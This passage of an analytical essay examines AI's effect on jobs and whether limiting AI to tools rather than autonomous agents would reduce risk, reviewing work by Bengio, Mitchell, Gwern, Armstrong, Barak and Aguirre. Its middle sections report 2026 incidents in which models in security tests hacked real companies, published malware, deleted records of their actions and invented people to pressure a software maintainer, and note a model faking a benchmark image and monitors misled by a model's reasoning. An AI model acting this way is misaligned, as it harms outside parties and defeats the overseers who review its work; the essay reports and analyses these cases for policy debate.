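People can lose their usefulness to employers without losing their income. Pensioners are the best example. They do little paid work and cannot threaten to strike, yet they receive some of the largest payments governments make, partly because they vote.

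Brynjolfsson replies that people who are no longer needed for production would depend on whoever controls the technology. A government or company could promise them an income and later withdraw it, and they would have little to bargain with. Economists once recommended free trade on the understanding that the winners would compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and mostly did not compensate them.

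The record of redistribution also comes from economies in which most voters worked and governments relied on taxing their wages, so it is not evidence of what governments would do if neither were true. Qatar shows that a state can be generous to citizens whose labour it hardly needs while excluding the people who do the work. Barnett and colleagues limit their reassurance to citizens of high-income democracies. Someone in a poor country whose export industry disappears may have no claim on the taxes of the country that owns the machines.

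Many wages could also fall well before there was enough new wealth to pay everyone $150,000. Output would take about 51 years to increase tenfold at 4.6 percent annual growth, the rate in the median run of Sytsma's Agent World, and about 14 years at 18 percent, the rate in Korinek's highest scenario. People would need larger benefits while the economy was not yet much richer, which is when Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power matters most.

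*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) argues that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague, under-tested and hard to reconcile with economic history. It also objects that the idea of a Turing Trap hides the possibility of democratic control over technology. It blames an economic system that concentrates the wealth from automation, and asks why people contest the automation of office work when they often accept it in factories. Brynjolfsson and Barnett's group could agree that much will depend on ownership and politics, but they disagree about whether people who no longer earn wages could still win the political argument.

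### Freelance projects that AI can finish

In October 2025, full automation was a long way off, at least for freelance work. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, such as animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis, most of which professionals had already completed for clients. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the professional did and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the two results, and the agent succeeds if its work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects.

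By July 2026 the best score was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported scores of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent's score therefore rose from about one project in 40 to two in five within 13 months. Both better models and changes in testing contributed to this rise. For the July tests, the center gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI to criticise its drafts.

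The index is closer to real employment than an exam is, because most of its projects were originally paid work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. In July, agents did no worse on long projects than on short ones.

But the 41.3 percent figure applies only to these projects, not to jobs in general. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, work that requires dealing with other people, and work whose results take time to judge. The projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance site Upwork. The score also counts a $200 project as much as a $10,000 one, so it doesn't measure the share of earnings at risk.

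An employer also has to find the good results among the bad ones. In July the center allowed up to $150 of computing for each attempt by the best model. A client who spent that much every time, at a success rate of 15.8 percent, would have paid about $950 for each usable project, while the professionals charged $633 on average. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the client would pay about $363. Replacing a freelancer could thus go from costing more to costing less within months, although somebody still has to check the work. When the center had an AI do the checking, the AI overestimated the success of newer models by a factor of two to three. One model had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and a judge could discover this only by opening the three-dimensional design.

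Standards differ between employers too. In November, Hong tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). A model can therefore satisfy many clients who buy a single product and still not be good enough to join the staff.

### Missing jobs and a smaller share

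AI's capabilities are weak evidence of how employers have used it. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to companies hiring fewer people rather than to layoffs, and name AI as a possible cause.

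The timing makes it unlikely that AI explains the whole gap. ChatGPT was less than six months old in April 2023, and two and a half years later agents could still finish almost none of the freelance projects. Higher interest rates and overhiring during the pandemic could also have reduced recruitment. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

AI could still have contributed without doing anyone's whole job. If a tool lets ten people do the work of eleven, a company can leave the next vacancy unfilled without laying anyone off. Some companies may also have stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare similar occupations or companies that differ mainly in how much they use AI, rather than rely on a national total.

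Workers' share of income has fallen too. Employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If that continues, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half.

Brynjolfsson would predict this decline, but it began long before modern AI. Acemoglu and colleagues report that between 1981 and 2016, labour's share fell from 58 to 52 percent of national income and from 74 to 46 percent of the value added by manufacturers. They attribute this largely to automation, chiefly by industrial robots and ordinary software. Their figures and the new one use different measures of income, so they aren't directly comparable.

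The AI boom could also lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, the value that equipment loses as it ages, and chips in data centres lose value quickly. High profits at the companies that sell those chips also reduce labour's share. A smaller share does not necessarily mean lower pay. If the economy grows by 10 percent and labour's share falls from 52 to 50 percent, workers as a group still receive almost 6 percent more.

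### Work without AGI

A strict limit on autonomy would rule out some of the agents that now complete freelance projects, because they work for hours without direction. Much of the job displacement could happen anyway. A client who sends a brief and decides whether to accept the resulting floor plan already makes the main decisions. If the law required a designer to approve each stage, one designer might still do the work of several. The analyst whose time on a market study fell from 100 hours to 28 remained in charge throughout, but clients would have to order about 3.6 times as many studies to keep every analyst busy.

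A ban on AGI would still allow driverless taxis and programs that translate, read scans or answer customers' questions. Aguirre accepts this and expects AI tools to displace workers on a large scale even if nobody builds AGI. Avoiding AGI is therefore a poor way to protect particular jobs.

AI that extends what workers can do would do more to prevent the complete collapse of wages that Barnett and colleagues predict. As long as valuable work requires people at some steps, employers have to pay for those steps, and workers keep some power to refuse. How much workers earn depends on what the steps require. A doctor who can recognise a dangerous diagnosis that the program missed has scarce expertise and could earn more than before. If the law only required a person to press a button, almost anyone could do the job, and it would probably pay poorly.

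## Which dangers a tool-only policy removes and which it leaves

A person whose whole job is to press a button gives little protection against a machine that is about to do something disastrous. Premise 3 assumes that people keep real control of useful systems, and that this control removes most of the danger AGI would bring. What its defenders fear most is loss of control, in which AI works against people's interests and they can no longer stop it. Their argument has three steps:

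1. To escape control, a system must pursue a goal over many steps, deal with obstacles in many domains, and do both better than people can check.
2. A system that lacks any one of these abilities cannot escape in this way.
3. A tool lacks at least one of them.

AlphaFold cannot plan a break-in, however well it predicts protein structures. A weak general agent makes mistakes that people notice. A highly capable model that only answers questions stops once it has answered.

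### Why agency is dangerous

Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the three properties that LawZero also uses to describe agency: intelligence, goals and affordances. A person with locked-in syndrome may be very intelligent but cannot act. A chess program has the goal of winning but no knowledge beyond the board. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three properties to escape control, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of escape. Some kinds might remain possible because the properties come in degrees and several narrow agents might work together.

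One worry about giving an agent goals is that nobody can list everything it must not do, and a very capable agent is good at finding loopholes. Another is that, even when the instructions are right, training may teach the agent an aim that produces good behaviour in every test but unintended behaviour after release.

Whatever its goal, an agent is more likely to achieve it if nobody switches it off and if it has more money, computing power and influence. It can therefore come to protect itself and seek power without malice and without anyone asking it to. While such an agent is weaker than people, its best plan may be to behave well and wait. Bengio and colleagues don't expect a bargain with it to last, because bargains hold when each side can hurt or help the other. A system scored only on the accuracy of its predictions has no comparable reason to stay switched on.

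This argument is about incentives and includes no probability estimate. Bengio and colleagues rely on the precautionary principle, under which caution is warranted when a possible harm is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown. The principle is easier to accept if tools provide most of the benefits, so premise 3 is more persuasive to people who already believe premise 2.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book against superintelligence, raises a practical objection. It argues that developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training a model to succeed at harder tasks tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If this is right, developers might not know how to make very capable tools, even if such tools would be as safe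 as premise 3 says.

### More autonomy, more risk

Bengio and colleagues worry mainly about future systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, apply a similar argument to products already on sale. They grade systems by how much of a program the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
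| Router | When the program takes each path | How each path works |
| Tool call | How a function runs, including its inputs | What the functions do |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Nothing |

Mitchell and colleagues consider 14 values, such as privacy, accuracy and efficiency, and ask how each changes as people give up control. Some risks exist at every level of autonomy. A language model that only prints text can still state falsehoods, though an agent may also act on them and make further mistakes. For privacy, safety and security, the risk rises with autonomy, because an agent with access to more systems can do more damage before anyone notices. More autonomy could save time if the agent is accurate, but could waste it if someone has to fix the agent's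 errors. They find no clear benefit in full autonomy and would keep some human control even over an AGI.

The paper draws on product descriptions, surveys, news reports and earlier research, and does not measure how often harm occurs at each level. Its claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is also much less plausible now, because coding agents write and run new code all day and customers pay for them to do so.

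The scale also leaves out what a system can reach, which affects how much harm it can do at any level. One of the paper's own examples shows this. An agent with access to a bank account could empty it, even if the agent can use only functions that people wrote, while an agent that writes its own code on an isolated computer can't touch the account.

### The security tests of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. In a typical test, a model is given a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find hidden data. Developers use these tests to learn what a criminal could do with the model, so they switch off the safeguards that would block hacking in a product.

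Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. They didn't limit where Claude could look, and a configuration error had left the internet connection open. The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
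- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped when it recognised that the target was real.

Anthropic first judged these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In September, after finding a fourth case, it revised that view and blamed recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which Claude explained away evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that it was on the real internet, the model mentioned possible harm more often but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued in reruns.

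In its four cases, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. By contrast, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over six days in July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and some models tried to delete or alter records of their actions. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a security benchmark.

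The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found deception in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept harmful code. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

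Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May. Google says the model stopped each time it recognised a real company, and Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal asked, according to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026).

These incidents don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. Anthropic's July review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found 10 among 122. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within bounds, which may make a model more likely to break the rules. Newer models seem to do better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

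The incidents support part of Bengio's argument. People gave the agents a hostile goal, but the agents also adopted aims that nobody had given them, such as obtaining money, winning a stranger's trust or hiding what they had done, because these helped with the task. Bengio and colleagues expect more capable agents to pursue self-preservation for the same reason. However, neither Anthropic nor AISI describes a model that resisted being shut down, and neither found one with a lasting aim of its own.

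A strict limit on autonomy would probably have prevented most of this. Anthropic's runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours with no human turns in between, and a person who had to approve every contact with an outside system would have had many chances to refuse. But the limit wouldn't stop a criminal from asking a passive model for help with a break-in.

### Dangers that come from people

The table sorts the main dangers by where they come from. "User" includes companies and governments that run AI as well as individuals.

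| Danger | Main source | Effect of a strict limit on autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| AI escapes control and pursues its own aims | Capability, generality and autonomy together | Removes most of it |
| An agent does harm while carrying out a task | Autonomy; capability makes it worse | Removes most of it |
| Crime, fraud and weapons | User and capability | Slows people who obey the limit |
| Mass persuasion | User and capability | Little |
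| Surveillance | User; narrow capability is enough | Little |
| Concentration of power | User, capability and generality | Removes part of it |
| Mistakes that people approve | User; more capable systems may invite more trust | Could make it worse |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Generality and many users' choices | Slows it |

Misuse is the clearest example of a danger that a tool-only policy leaves in place. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre points out that someone who wants a chemical weapon today has to find chemists and persuade them to do something plainly wrong. A capable model could provide the same skill without a chemist's moral objections. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even their Scientist AI, which only estimates probabilities, could help a user design a bioweapon or propaganda, and they propose that it refuse to give answers that carry too much risk. Anthropic's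 *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including attempts to use Claude for hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse.

Autonomy still matters to misuse, because a criminal who had to carry out every step of an attack by hand would be slower and could attack fewer targets. But a rule against agents is unlikely to deter someone who is already breaking the law, and anyone with a copy of an open model could connect it to software that lets it act. AISI considers ordinary security practice the most effective response to increasingly capable agents, and this defence works whether or not AGI is banned.

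An AI needs no autonomy beyond conversation to persuade people, so a tool-only policy leaves this danger in place. Aguirre predicts that companies will move from feeds that select addictive content to AI that creates it for each person, and that they will use AI assistants as a new way to sell to people. He doesn't estimate how strongly such content would affect anyone. He proposes giving assistants a legal duty to put their users' interests first, much like a lawyer's duty to a client. This would change whom assistants serve, and it would be just as useful for an autonomous agent as for a chatbot.

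A tool-only policy leaves the danger of surveillance in place. A face-recognition program can be as narrow as AlphaFold, and police officers can approve every arrest it leads to, but having people fully in charge would not protect the person arrested.

Power can concentrate in companies, governments or AI systems themselves. Aguirre thinks a ban on AGI would do most to prevent the last of these, and would also deny companies and governments a machine that could replace whole groups of people. But they could still control the best tools. Releasing powerful models openly would spread that control, but users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so Aguirre wants strong restrictions on what developers release. Those restrictions would limit misuse but make it harder to prevent the concentration of power. He hopes to ease this conflict with public or non-profit developers and public ownership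 of shares in AI companies, though he concedes that neither will appear without deliberate effort.

Writing in 2025, Aguirre answered the question of whether people can manage AI tools at all with "a clear...maybe". He thought they probably could as long as the tools remained comparable to the most advanced systems of that time. Models have improved enormously since then, so his reassurance now applies to fewer of them.

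### Approval without checking

A limit on autonomy works by making people approve a system's actions, and people get used to approving them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that users are more likely to place unwarranted trust in a system that is right most of the time.

An invented example shows how a better tool could lead to worse results. A benefits office uses a program that makes one mistake in every 100 decisions. The staff catch 90 percent of the mistakes, so one decision in every 1,000 goes out wrong. The office then buys a better program, which makes one mistake in every 500 decisions. The staff now see so few mistakes that they skim, and they catch only 30 percent, so 1.4 decisions in every 1,000 go out wrong. If the staff had kept catching 90 percent, the figure would have been 0.2.

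Checking works best when the checker has information that doesn't come from the system being checked. In 1980 American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. As Mitchell and colleagues recount, people discovered the false alarm by comparing different warning systems. An officer who could see only one system could not have made that comparison.

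Anthropic's investigation found the same weakness in an automated checker. One of its AI monitors flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described everything as a simulation. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half. A person who approves an agent's plan after reading the agent's explanation could make the same mistake. Requiring approval for every step might increase the risk, because people read later requests less carefully when there are hundreds in a day. People would probably have more control if they approved only a few important decisions, with time and independent information for each.

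### Losing influence without a takeover

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI system ever deceives or disobeys anyone. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. When people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in another. For example, a company that employs almost nobody can still spend its profits lobbying for laws that suit it.

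Each step towards dependence on AI may look sensible to the person who takes it. A ministry might start by asking an AI to summarise reports, then to recommend policies. Ten years later the minister still signs every decision, but the department has stopped training people who could propose an alternative. None of these systems has to be an AGI, so a ban on AGI would not prevent this dependence. A tool-only policy would slow it by keeping people involved in some of the decisions, provided they still knew enough to disagree with the AI.

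The argument identifies a pressure on human influence but doesn't establish how far it would go. Pensioners, for example, keep a good deal of influence through their votes. A slow change also gives people time to notice and resist, which a sudden takeover would not. But resisting gets harder as people lose skills, and a ministry that wanted to change course would need years to train new staff. Kulveit and colleagues argue convincingly that human approval doesn't prove human control, though their claim that the loss of control would become irreversible is more speculative.

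### Limiting power instead of capability

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is how much it can change in the world. Power depends heavily on what people connect the system to. A company can use a very capable agent if it gives the agent only the access its job requires, monitors the agent and can shut it off. This is why they deny that AGI marks a point of no return.

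Kapoor and Narayanan's position is closer to Bengio's than it looks. Their term "power" means nearly the same as "affordances", one of the three properties Bengio and colleagues describe. If removing any one of those properties is enough, then restricting what an agent can reach should work as well as leaving out its goals. They disagree about whether such a restriction would hold against a system much more capable than the people who designed it.

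The incidents of 2026 are evidence both that restricting access works and that it can fail. Anthropic believes that none of its four cases would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. In AISI's tests, a careful maintainer and ordinary security practice stopped the worst attempts. But OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, so their capability gave them power that no one had granted. AISI also warns that in several of its cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, which might not stop a more capable agent. Restricting access is worth doing under any policy, but it becomes less reliable as models get better at finding ways around it.

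A tool-only policy also does little about gradual disempowerment, because people grant the access themselves. A hospital might let an agent order medicines without a pharmacist's approval after a year in which staff never had to correct it. That would be a reasonable decision, but a nearby hospital that still paid a pharmacist to approve every order would soon be under pressure to justify its higher costs.

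## Whether AI tools would stay tools

A hospital that stops requiring its pharmacist's approval has turned a tool into an agent without buying a new model. Premise 4 is that developers and states can prevent enough such changes to hold AI short of AGI. Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they would face strong pressure to allow these changes, because agents are worth more to their users than tools and learn better. Either claim about agents could be true without the other, since the first is about markets and the second about machine learning.

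### What users pay for

The economic argument has four premises:

1. People want results, and advice is only a means to them.
2. A person who has to approve or carry out each step slows the system down, and this matters more as the rest of the system gets faster.
3. As the system improves, the person catches fewer of its mistakes and adds more of their own.
4. Where people compete, those who remove the human step beat those who keep it.

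Users will therefore choose agents unless agents are considerably worse than tools.

A driver who asks Google Maps for a route would rather get there without driving. The second premise is Amdahl's law again. Gwern applies it to high-speed share trading, where waiting for a person can be a severe disadvantage.

Gwern's evidence for the third premise comes from "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, human players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly lost because the person made a mistake, sometimes just a slip of the mouse, and the human role shrank to preparing openings.

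Chess suits this argument unusually well because games are easy to repeat and their results are undisputed, so players could see when human help stopped improving play. A ministry that takes policy advice from an AI may wait years to learn whether its officials improved on that advice, and even then may not agree on the answer. The first premise also has exceptions, because some people want to choose their own medical treatment as well as recover. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

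### What machines learn by choosing

Gwern also argues that a system will learn more from the same resources if it can choose its data, how long to compute and which experiments to run, because some data are much more useful for learning than others. The methods that train a system to act can also train it to make these choices. Gwern concludes that the best system for answering questions will be an agent.

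Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material fails, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees, to within one degree. It would need on the order of a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if it could choose each temperature and test the middle of the remaining range every time.

AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself. Programs that learn only from human games can also be helpless against terrible strategies, because good players never use such strategies and the programs therefore have no examples to learn from.

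The argument depends on a very broad meaning of "action". Gwern's examples of actions include a network concentrating on one part of an image, spending longer on a hard question or selecting its next training example. All of these happen inside the developer's computers. A language model can do such things for hours, return an answer and stop, and Aguirre would still class it as a passive oracle. Only experiments and other contact with the outside world need the kind of autonomy he wants to limit.

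Even there, a program can choose an experiment without carrying it out. If an engineer had to approve and run each of the ten temperature tests, one a day, the search would take ten days, still far better than a thousand random tests. The intelligence argument is therefore good evidence against programs that learn passively from fixed data, but weaker evidence against programs that wait for people to act. The delay matters more when a search needs thousands of steps.

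### A short proof and its conditions

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match or exceed a tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can choose only to communicate. It therefore gives the same answer as the tool when acting would not help, and does better when it would.

Gwern's proof depends on two conditions. The agent needs enough data to learn where it should not act, and it must operate long enough to make up for its losses while learning. For example, a clinic's program that can order blood tests on its own might waste $8,000 on unnecessary tests before it learns to leave the ordering to doctors. That costs 40 cents per patient if the clinic has 20,000 patients, but $20 per patient if it has 400, and the smaller clinic would have done better to buy a program that only gave advice. Gwern adds that a reader could accept the proof and still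 think that tools and agents are equally intelligent, because it only shows that agents need not do worse.

The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, but developers get whatever their training produces. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train. A tool might therefore outperform an agent trained on the same budget.

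The proof's biggest gap on safety is that it measures success by the user's goal, so harm to other people counts only if the goal includes it. An agent's ability to behave like a tool also does little for safety if the agent doesn't use it. In the security tests of 2026, Anthropic's models could have stopped when they saw signs that their targets were real, but they mostly carried on.

### A tool that recommends an agent

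Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools want to become agents*, describes how a tool might lead to an agent even if nobody planned one. Someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most effective of them. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it, and the smarter the AI, the better this plan becomes. A less explicit plan might create an agent as a side effect of something complicated, or arrange for people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

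One reader objected that a tool does nothing by default, and that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would disobey if it created an agent that carried on. Armstrong replied that "suggest a plan and stop" doesn't limit what the plan contains, so the program can stop as instructed after recommending something that keeps going. He acknowledged that this was a toy example and that finding out how far it applies to real systems would take a much longer project.

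A person still has to accept the recommendation, and can refuse if they understand what it would do. Armstrong suggests that the tool might hide that part of the plan, but this also assumes that the tool benefits in some way when people carry out its plans. A program that only scores plans, and gains nothing when they are carried out, has no such incentive. Bengio's rule against rewarding predictions for their consequences is meant to prevent that incentive from arising.

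Another reader asked how anyone would keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". That has turned out to be the more realistic worry. Developers connected chatbots to browsers, files and programming tools because they saw the advantage themselves, not because a chatbot deceived them into doing it.

Gwern thinks this can happen even to Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool. It only displays routes, but millions of drivers follow them, which changes congestion, and their phones send back data on the result. Gwern assumes that Google also tests variations to see which ones people use most. He calls this whole system a "secret agent" that pursues traffic and advertising revenue. That stretches the word "agent" a long way, since people at Google choose what to optimise and a person drives each car. But the example shows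 that a system can have a great deal of influence even if a rule requires a human to take the final step.

### Prediction as the source of intelligence

*GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”*, a May 2023 post by computer scientist Boaz Barak, compares language models to forklifts. A strongwoman can carry 300 kilograms, but Barak can lift more with a forklift, and the forklift has no plans of its own. He thinks language models can supply intelligence in the same way to the people or other AIs that use them.

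Barak concluded from how developers use their computing power that tools and agents would specialise more than compete. He estimated that 99.9 percent of the computing behind a model such as GPT-3.5 went into training it to predict the next piece of text in a fixed collection, with only a thin "adapter" added to make it a chatbot or an agent. A fixed collection provides an enormous number of examples at once, whereas a system that had to act and wait for a reward each time could never take trillions of training steps.

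This is a good reply to the claim that machines must act to become intelligent. The 99.9 percent figure is probably out of date, though, because developers have since trained models much more on long tasks with rewards. The reply doesn't address the economic argument, and Barak did not intend it to. He expected people to build useful agents and did not think humans must always stay in the loop.

His account also makes premise 4 harder to defend. If the predictor contains nearly all the intelligence, then anyone who has it can build an agent for a small fraction of what the predictor cost. A commenter on his post pointed out that people were already doing this with AutoGPT, a program that ran a language model in a loop to pursue a goal, and that competition would push them to continue. A state could not rely on agents being too expensive for companies to build.

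### Where the law requires a person

Laws sometimes prevent companies from removing the human step even when doing so would be profitable. Airliners fly on autopilot for most of a flight, but regulators still require pilots. A drug company needs an ethics committee's approval for a trial however good its software is, and in most places only licensed professionals may prescribe medicines. Advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers, had no such law, and the human role dwindled as soon as it stopped helping.

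These rules show that people can resist economic pressure for decades. They work best where a licence already exists, the harm is visible and somebody can be held responsible for it. They can also be revised, as the driverless taxis on American streets show. Gwern expected the same in warfare, and noted that by 2019 the Pentagon had begun to move away from its promises to keep a person in control of lethal drones.

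Requiring a human also doesn't guarantee that the human is useful. Gwern points out that human error now causes most airline accidents, and doubts that a pilot supervising an autopilot clearly makes the flight safer. Most office work has no equivalent of a pilot's licence. Anyone may write software, so employers had no legal reason to delay using agents for programming, and agents have spread furthest there.

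### The spread of agents since 2023

*When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic's account of its own work, describes the change from tool to agent. Between 2023 and 2025, its staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into their files. Then agents began to edit whole files. By June 2026, agents ran the code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. Claude's share of the code the company adopted rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026.

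Claude wrote more than 90 percent of Anthropic's code in September, according to the prospectus for the company's stock market listing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define what counts as a contribution or explain how much of the code people altered before using it. The daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average, but volume is a poor measure of progress. When the increase was eightfold, Anthropic said that figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, and its research staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold.

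After coding, AI has also taken on more research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, and it did none of the work entirely without people.

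People reviewed very little of what the agents did. About 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August, nearly six for every employee. They made more than a billion decisions that month. If employees had had to approve every decision, each would have handled about 190,000. Instead, an automated monitor checked every action and blocked one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people looked at roughly 50 of the most serious cases.

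Anthropic has commercial reasons to publicise such numbers, since it sells the same agents, and outsiders can only partly check the numbers. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help probably caused most of the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it might have helped competitors.

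One of Anthropic's experiments bears directly on the intelligence argument. Researchers gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They measured how far the agents closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. Gwern would predict this of a system that can choose its experiments. However, people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

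Adoption looks slower and more mixed elsewhere. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists early that year, in which 81 percent had tried chatbots for research but only 20 percent had adopted coding agents. Anthropic also analysed about 400,000 coding sessions for *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction when the person knew more about the subject.

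At least in programming, people still choose the goals but no longer control the steps. Gwern was right about the direction of the change, which took only two or three years where no law prevented it. It could happen so quickly because, as Barak rightly said, one underlying model can serve as both tool and agent. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents leave people nothing to do.

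### Limits on computing

If companies won't voluntarily limit themselves to building AI tools, governments would have to require it. Aguirre explains how they could do this in *How to not build AGI*, part of *Keep the Future Human*. His plan starts with hardware because software is easy to copy and move across borders, while advanced AI chips are scarce, expensive and made by very few companies.

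He would limit any AI output to 10²⁷ calculations in total, including those used to train the model, and any system to 10²⁰ calculations a second. At that speed, a system would reach the total in about four months. Developers would have to report any model above a hundredth of either limit. The chips themselves could enforce the rules, since manufacturers can build in features that reveal a chip's location, restrict which other chips it may connect to, or switch it off unless a regulator keeps renewing its permission.

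The United States and China would each have to decide against building superintelligence, then agree on limits that both could verify. Aguirre proposes an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Countries that stayed out would lose access to the best chips.

This is the most practical part of his plan, because a government can count calculations much more easily than it can measure intelligence. Its main weakness, which he acknowledges, is that better methods get more out of the same computing. In its prospectus, Anthropic credits Claude's work on its own successors with this kind of saving, so the limits might have to fall faster than he expected when he proposed them in March 2025. The limits are mainly a barrier to superintelligence, and he admits that unless they were quite low, they probably wouldn't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society.

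Aguirre's total is also hard to calculate because it includes every earlier computation that could have changed the output, back to the point where a person made a significant change. Taken literally, this definition would include the work of agents that wrote the training code or prepared the data. A company with 30,000 agents helping to build its next model would have trouble even estimating the total.

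### Liability for the combination

For AGI itself, Aguirre relies on liability and licences that become stricter as a system combines more of his three properties (high capability, generality and autonomy). The developer of a system with all three would be liable for any harm it did, even if nobody had been careless. Victims could claim the full amount from any of the companies responsible, and executives could face criminal penalties for the worst misconduct. Developers could return to ordinary liability by showing that their system was weak, narrow, passive or provably controllable.

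Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give working definitions of the properties and sort systems into tiers.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | No requirement | No requirement |
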